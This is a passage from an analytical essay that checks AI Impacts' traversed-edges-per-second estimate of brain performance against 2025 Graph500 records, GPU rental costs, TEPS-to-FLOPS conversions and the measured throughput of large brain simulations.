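NVIDIA's record run allows a rough test of the forecast because it used hardware of a kind that can be rented. Neither AI Impacts nor NVIDIA made this calculation, and the rental price is its weakest part. In WEKA's *What It Actually Costs to Run Intelligence at Scale*, a panel discussion on the storage company's website, one speaker put a guaranteed on-demand GPU at $10 an hour or more, without naming the model. The table uses $10 per chip-hour, and also an assumed $2 in case $10 is far too high for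 an H100. The forecast column applies AI Impacts' growth rate to the 10.5 years from May 2015 to November 2025.

| Brain estimate | Hourly cost in 2015 | Forecast for Nov 2025 | Record run at $10 per chip | Record run at $2 per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 TTEPS | $4,700 | $11 | $3,600 | $720 |
| 107 TTEPS | $28,000 | $66 | $21,000 | $4,300 |
| 640 TTEPS | $170,000 | $395 | $128,000 | $26,000 |

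At $10 per chip-hour, the run cost $0.20 per GTEPS-hour, so the price had barely fallen in ten years. At $2 per chip-hour, the price had fallen 6.5-fold. AI Impacts had expected a fall of about 420-fold, which would require an H100 to cost three cents an hour.

Rental prices also cover the building, the staff and the owner's profit, so they are not quite a fair comparison. By AI Impacts' accounting, the low end would cost $100 an hour if each chip came to about $12,000 over five years, including its share of the network and electricity. H100s typically sold for more than twice that. The forecast for the low end was therefore too early, but perhaps by much less than the $10 price suggests. The high end is much further off, since TEPS would have to become about 250 times cheaper by 2029, even starting from the $2 price.

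Single machines do far better on price, but only on small graphs. In Graph500's November 2025 efficiency ranking, a server in Changsha called Tianhe-HNU scores 1,845 GTEPS on 83 watts. Its score equals that of 37 chips in the record cluster. It would meet AI Impacts' forecast if it cost no more than about $50,000, which is plausible, but the ranking doesn't include prices. Ten such servers have a combined score equal to the low end of the brain estimate.

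However, Tianhe-HNU searched a graph at scale 26, with about a billion edges. The brain has at least 170,000 times as many synapses. The largest graph searched by a single machine at more than 1,000 GTEPS is at scale 30, with 17 billion edges. A network the size of the brain would have to be split among many machines, and the traffic between them makes large searches slow and expensive.

In 2015, AI Impacts found that an iPad 3, at $349.99 and 0.03 GTEPS, cost exactly as much per GTEPS-hour as Sequoia, and concluded that this price probably varied little with the size of the machine. That conclusion has held up less well than AI Impacts' warning that a cheap device produces too few TEPS to run a brain efficiently.

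### Converting TEPS to FLOPS

AI Impacts also used the ratio of 1.9 GTEPS per TFLOPS to express its brain estimate in FLOPS, the more common unit. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* divides 18,000 and 640,000 GTEPS by 1.9 and arrives at about 0.9 to 33.7 × 10^16 FLOPS, or 9 to 337 PFLOPS. (The accompanying text quotes 1.7, the mean of the eight machines, but the calculation uses the median.)

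Most of the leading machines in that sample were IBM Blue Gene/Qs of the same design as Sequoia, so their ratios were bound to look consistent. Other machines have very different ratios. In the table, eos-dfw is the record cluster, and its HPL score is estimated from that of EOS.

| Source of the ratio | GTEPS per TFLOPS | Brain, low end (PFLOPS) | Brain, high end (PFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' eight machines | 1.9 | 9.5 | 337 |
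| Eos-dfw | 1.4 | 13 | 470 |
| Fugaku | 0.46 | 39 | 1,390 |
| Frontier | 0.022 | 820 | 29,000 |

Fugaku's ratio raises the estimate fourfold and Frontier's raises it 87-fold. The choice of computer can thus matter more than all the uncertainty about synapses and firing rates combined. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating a brain as a network of spiking neurons requires 1,000 PFLOPS. AI Impacts' original range is entirely below that figure, but the range based on Frontier's ratio is mostly above it. All four rows are above Eric Drexler's estimate that less than one PFLOPS would match the brain's basic functions.

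AI Impacts made the conversion conditional on brains having a ratio similar to that of computers, but had not investigated whether they do. The ratios in the table give little reason to expect this, because they depend on each machine's network and the quality of its Graph500 code. The conversion also loses a main advantage of TEPS, which was to estimate the brain's performance without counting its arithmetic.

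## Is a traversed edge comparable to a signal between neurons?

If a computer matches the brain in TEPS, that could support three claims: that it moves signals as fast as a brain, that it could simulate a brain, or that it could do what a brain does. The claim about signals is defensible, although skipped edges alone could make the computer's score three to eleven times too high. The claim about simulation is weaker, because actual simulations deliver far fewer synaptic events per second than TEPS scores suggest. Whether a computer could do what a brain does depends largely on software, which TEPS doesn't measure.

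### How much a spike carries

AI Impacts assumed that traversing an edge is enough to reproduce the effect of a spike. This would be wrong if a spike carried much more information than a traversed edge. Spikes differ mainly in when they occur, so the information each one carries depends on how precise its timing is. One AI Impacts author expected a difference of less than about a factor of two. Finer timing adds little, because doubling the number of moments at which a neuron can fire adds only one bit per spike.

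*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), the Open Philanthropy report mentioned earlier, cites a rough estimate of about 10 bits per spike by Paul Christiano, one of the organisation's technical advisers. That would fit a neuron that fires about once a second with millisecond precision, since its spike can fall into any of 1,000 one-millisecond slots and log2(1,000) is about 10.

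Checking an edge produces one bit of information, which is whether the vertex at the other end is new. But a computer must also send an address. At scale 41 it takes 41 bits to identify a vertex, so a message identifying both ends of an edge needs 82 bits before compression. A brain doesn't need addresses because each axon already leads to its targets, but a computer simulating a brain does, and 10 more bits for the timing would not make the message much longer. It therefore seems reasonable to treat a traversed edge as comparable to a signal between neurons when measuring the load on a computer.

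How many times each spike is counted matters more. AI Impacts counts a spike once for every synapse it reaches, or thousands of times. Christiano estimates the brain's total traffic at about 10^11 bytes per second between nearby neurons and 10^9 over long distances. The larger number is about what 10^11 neurons would produce if each fired once a second and each spike counted once. By this measure, a single V100, a GPU that cost about $10,000 in 2020, exceeds the brain 10-fold in memory traffic and 300-fold in traffic between chips. By AI Impacts' measure, a cluster of 8,192 newer GPUs still falls short of the high estimate for the brain.

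Carlsmith vetted neither estimate. Christiano's approach is suited to estimating how much information the brain moves. AI Impacts' approach is better for estimating the work of a simulation, in which the computer has to update every receiving neuron separately.

### Signals inside neurons

AI Impacts counted only communication between neurons, which it acknowledged might make its estimate too low. It argued that signals that travel far in the brain nearly always pass between neurons, and that long distances are what make communication resource-intensive.

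Carlsmith objects that the brain may have more relevant "edges" than synapses and more "vertices" than neurons, since signals also interact within dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its input. Other cells and slower chemical signals probably add little traffic. For example, a nerve ending may fire several hundred times before it releases one packet of neuropeptides, a class of slow chemical messengers. Leaving out dendrites is a more serious omission, although communication is hard to separate from computation over such short distances.

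### The shape of the graph

A Graph500 vertex has 32 links on average, while AI Impacts gives a neuron 3,600 to 6,400. AI Impacts expected this to matter little. Ten connected vertices with ten links each behave much like one vertex with about ninety, so the total number of edges should matter more than how they are grouped. It guessed that the cost of a search grows in proportion to

edges × log(edges)

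because a computer needs longer labels to tell more edges apart. The graph in NVIDIA's record run has 2^45 edges, and the brain has about 2^47.4 to 2^48.2 synapses. By this rule, each edge would cost only 5–7% more in a graph the size of the brain. Fugaku has already searched a graph with 141 trillion edges, about as many as AI Impacts' estimate of the synapses in the neocortex.

Having many links per neuron can even help a simulator. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) describes NEST GPU, a program that gives each processor a stand-in for every neuron on another processor that sends it signals. One message to the stand-in is then enough for all of that neuron's synapses on the processor. Most Graph500 vertices have too few links for this method to save many messages.

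Local wiring also makes a graph easier to traverse. AI Impacts noted that random graphs like those in Graph500 should be especially hard to traverse, whereas many of the brain's connections are short. Lu, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, reduced the heaviest traffic between GPUs by up to about half by choosing which neurons to put on each GPU.

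Brain activity is uneven. AI Impacts ignored differences in how often the brain uses each connection, since it knew of no reason to think that short connections are used more. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found that some regions fire much more than others and have denser connections, which overloads the processors that simulate them. Even so, the shape of the graph seems a smaller problem than the way Graph500 computes its scores.

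### The effect of skipped edges

The best Graph500 programs use direction-optimising search, which stops checking a vertex's edges as soon as it finds one neighbour in the frontier. Their TEPS scores still include the edges they skip, although AI Impacts described the benchmark as a search that sends information across every edge. A neuron adds up all its inputs, so a simulator can't stop after the first one and has to deliver every synaptic event.

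In Beamer's measurements on a single server, the direction-optimising program made one check for every 11.5 edges counted in its score. As a rough correction, if NVIDIA's program skipped the same share, 410 TTEPS would mean about 36 trillion checks per second. That is twice the low end of the brain estimate and a third of its geometric mean.

Dividing the record by 11.5 probably gives too low a figure, because a computer that has to check every edge can do so in a more orderly way. Beamer's faster top-down program made 1.87 billion checks per second, while the direction-optimising program scored 4.98 GTEPS, 2.7 times as many. Dividing the record by 2.7 instead gives about 154 trillion checks per second. Neither ratio was measured on a cluster, where checking every edge also means sending many more messages.

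| Machine | Official score (TTEPS) | Divided by 2.7 | Divided by 11.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia, 2014 | 24 | 9 | 2 |
| Fugaku, 2020 | 71 | 27 | 6 |
| Fugaku, 2025 | 204 | 77 | 18 |
| Eos-dfw, 2025 | 410 | 154 | 36 |

The correction changes when computers first matched the low end of the brain estimate, 18 trillion events per second. By official scores, Sequoia did so in 2014. Dividing the scores by 2.7 makes Fugaku the first, in 2020. Dividing them by 11.5 leaves Fugaku's best result just short and makes eos-dfw the first, in November 2025.

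### Weights, learning and timing

Delivering a spike also takes more work than checking an edge. The program has to look up the synapse's strength, and often its delay, then update the state of the receiving neuron. Graph500's shortest-path test is closer to this because its edges have lengths, but it has too few serious entrants to be very useful for comparison.

Real synapses also change with use. Carlsmith considers learning one of the largest uncertainties in estimating the brain's computing needs, with a best guess of 1 to 100 floating-point operations for each spike that arrives at a synapse. Large simulations mostly leave learning out. In CerebroSim the synapses are fixed, so the program can recreate them from random numbers when needed instead of storing them, which would not work if each synapse had its own history. In a test on a small part of the brain model, recreating synapses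 and using a more compact index reduced memory use to 22% of the original.

Traversed edges and signals between neurons also differ in timing. A breadth-first search processes each vertex once and ends after a few steps. NVIDIA's record search takes about 86 milliseconds, so even if it needed ten steps, they would average almost 9 milliseconds each, which is long enough to bundle a great many messages. A brain signals continuously, and brain simulators often advance in steps of one millisecond, with most neurons silent in any one step.

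Messages in CerebroSim average 357 bytes, while network links typically need packets of 4 to 8 kilobytes to reach full speed. Feng and colleagues got around this by using the brain's signal delays. A signal takes 76 simulation steps on average to arrive, so the program can group it with others and send it while the processors are doing other work. This raised the simulation's overall speed by 59–262% compared with standard methods.

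### What brain simulations achieve

AI Impacts' claim that its estimate is a lower bound for simulating a brain is hard to dispute as arithmetic, since a simulation that runs in real time and delivers every spike must handle as many synaptic events per second as the brain does. But it doesn't follow that a computer with the same TEPS score could run the simulation. Existing simulations give a way to check:

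events per second = synapses × firing rate / slow-down

The slow-down is the number of seconds the computer needs for one second of brain activity.

In 2012 IBM used Sequoia to simulate a network with 1.37 × 10^14 synapses. Wong, Preissl and colleagues (2012) reported in *10^14* that the simulation ran 1,542 times slower than real time, and stressed that it was not a biologically realistic brain. The network consisted of simulated cores from the TrueNorth chip design. In each core, 256 inputs cross 256 neurons, and each crossing is a synapse that is either on or off.

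Wong and colleagues gave no firing rate for this run. *Compass* (Preissl, Wong and colleagues, 2012) reports that an earlier run of the same program averaged 8.1 spikes per second on a machine with a sixth as many nodes. The table uses that rate for Sequoia too.

| Simulation | Synapses (trillions) | Spikes per second | Slow-down | Synaptic events per second (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compass, 16,384 nodes | 16 | 8.1 | 388 | 0.33 |
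| Compass, Sequoia | 137 | 8.1 (assumed) | 1,542 | 0.72 |
| Digital Brain, 14,012 GPUs | 47.8 | 7 | 65 | 5.1 |
| Digital Brain | 47.8 | 15 | 78.8 | 9.1 |
| Digital Brain | 47.8 | 30 | 118.8 | 12.1 |
| Mouse cortex, Fugaku | 0.026 | 10 (assumed) | 32 | 0.008 |

Sequoia's simulation delivered about 0.7 trillion synaptic events per second, while its Graph500 score that month was 15.4 TTEPS, 21 times higher. The true gap may be smaller. The Sequoia run had only about 30% more simulated cores per node than the earlier one but ran four times slower, so its neurons may have fired more often. Scaling the earlier run up to Sequoia's size gives 2 trillion events per second, about an eighth of the Graph500 score. But both event counts are too high because they include synapses that were switched off.

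Skipped edges could explain most of this gap. If Sequoia's search program skipped as many edges as Beamer's, it made about 1.3 trillion checks per second, between the two estimates for the simulation. The agreement could be partly luck, but it suggests the number of checks is a better guide to simulation speed than the official score.

Lu and colleagues' Digital Brain simulation has 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain. Its throughput may be only half the table's figure, because the inputs per neuron they describe imply about 24 trillion synapses instead of 47.8 trillion. Even the highest figure is below AI Impacts' low end for the brain and amounts to less than one billion events per second per GPU. NVIDIA's record run reached 50 billion TEPS per chip, though on much newer chips.

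The Digital Brain's results also show that a simulation spends time on work that TEPS doesn't count. When the firing rate rose more than fourfold, from 7 to 30 spikes per second, the simulation took only 1.8 times as long. Extrapolating to lower rates suggests that it would need about 50 seconds per simulated second even if no neuron fired, because the program must still update the neurons. At one spike per second, which is within AI Impacts' range for a real brain, the Digital Brain would deliver only about one trillion events per second and would spend most of its time on work other than delivering spikes.

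The mismatch is much larger when the simulated neurons are more detailed. The University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo (UEC, 2025) announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025) reports that each neuron was modeled as a tree of interacting compartments, and that one second of activity took about 32 seconds to compute. Even if each neuron fired ten times per simulated second, which is an assumed rate, Fugaku would have delivered only about 8 billion synaptic events per second of computing, roughly 1/25,000 of its best TEPS score. The simulation used nearly the whole machine, so calculations within neurons must have taken up most of its capacity.

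The largest of these projects can't be added to the table. CerebroSim ran 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, but Feng and colleagues report its speed as 24.44 PFLOPS, not as a slow-down at a known firing rate. That speed is about 1% of LineShine's HPL score, though the run used four fifths of the machine's nodes. The model needed at least 4,608 nodes to fit into memory, another requirement that TEPS doesn't measure. Golosio and colleagues expect NEST GPU to handle 100 trillion synapses on Germany's JUPITER, but their largest run had 2.59 trillion.

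AI Impacts' lower bound therefore holds for synaptic events in a real-time simulation of every neuron, but a TEPS score well above it may not be enough to run such a simulation. The bound does not apply to coarser models, and Carlsmith thinks it plausible that a model could perform the brain's tasks without representing every neuron and synapse.

### Doing what a brain does

Carlsmith estimates how many FLOPS would be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain. One of the report's four methods infers computing power from communication, on the reasoning that if two computers are about equal in communication and nothing else is known, the best guess is that they are about equal in computation too. Carlsmith discusses this method only briefly, hoping to encourage further work, and puts little weight on its results.

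AI Impacts' conversion of TEPS to FLOPS gave at least 9 PFLOPS, or roughly 10^16 FLOPS. Christiano's comparison with a V100 suggests 10^14 FLOPS or less. These two estimates, both based on communication, differ by a factor of at least 100. Memory complicates the V100 comparison, because storing the brain's synapses at one byte each would take about 3,000 to 30,000 of these GPUs.

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOPS is more likely than not enough for the task, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10^21. AI Impacts' converted range is 9 to 337 times 10^15 FLOPS. The two approaches start from similar numbers of synaptic events but assign them different amounts of arithmetic. Carlsmith's main estimates allow 1 to 100 floating-point operations per event, while AI Impacts' ratio of 1.9 GTEPS per TFLOPS implies about 530. That figure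 reflects how supercomputers balance arithmetic against communication, not what a synapse does.

None of these figures is a minimum, because the most efficient way to perform a task may not resemble the brain's. They also assume enough memory and bandwidth, and Carlsmith warns that the right software may be very hard to create.

The Digital Brain illustrates the software problem. Lu and colleagues fitted a smaller version of the model to one researcher's resting brain scans, and its signals then had an average correlation of 0.93 with the real ones. When they fed in activity from a picture-rating task done by the same researcher, the average correlation across the brain was 0.53. The full-size model has as many neurons as a person, but its synapse strengths are drawn at random from fitted distributions, so it contains nothing the researcher has learned.
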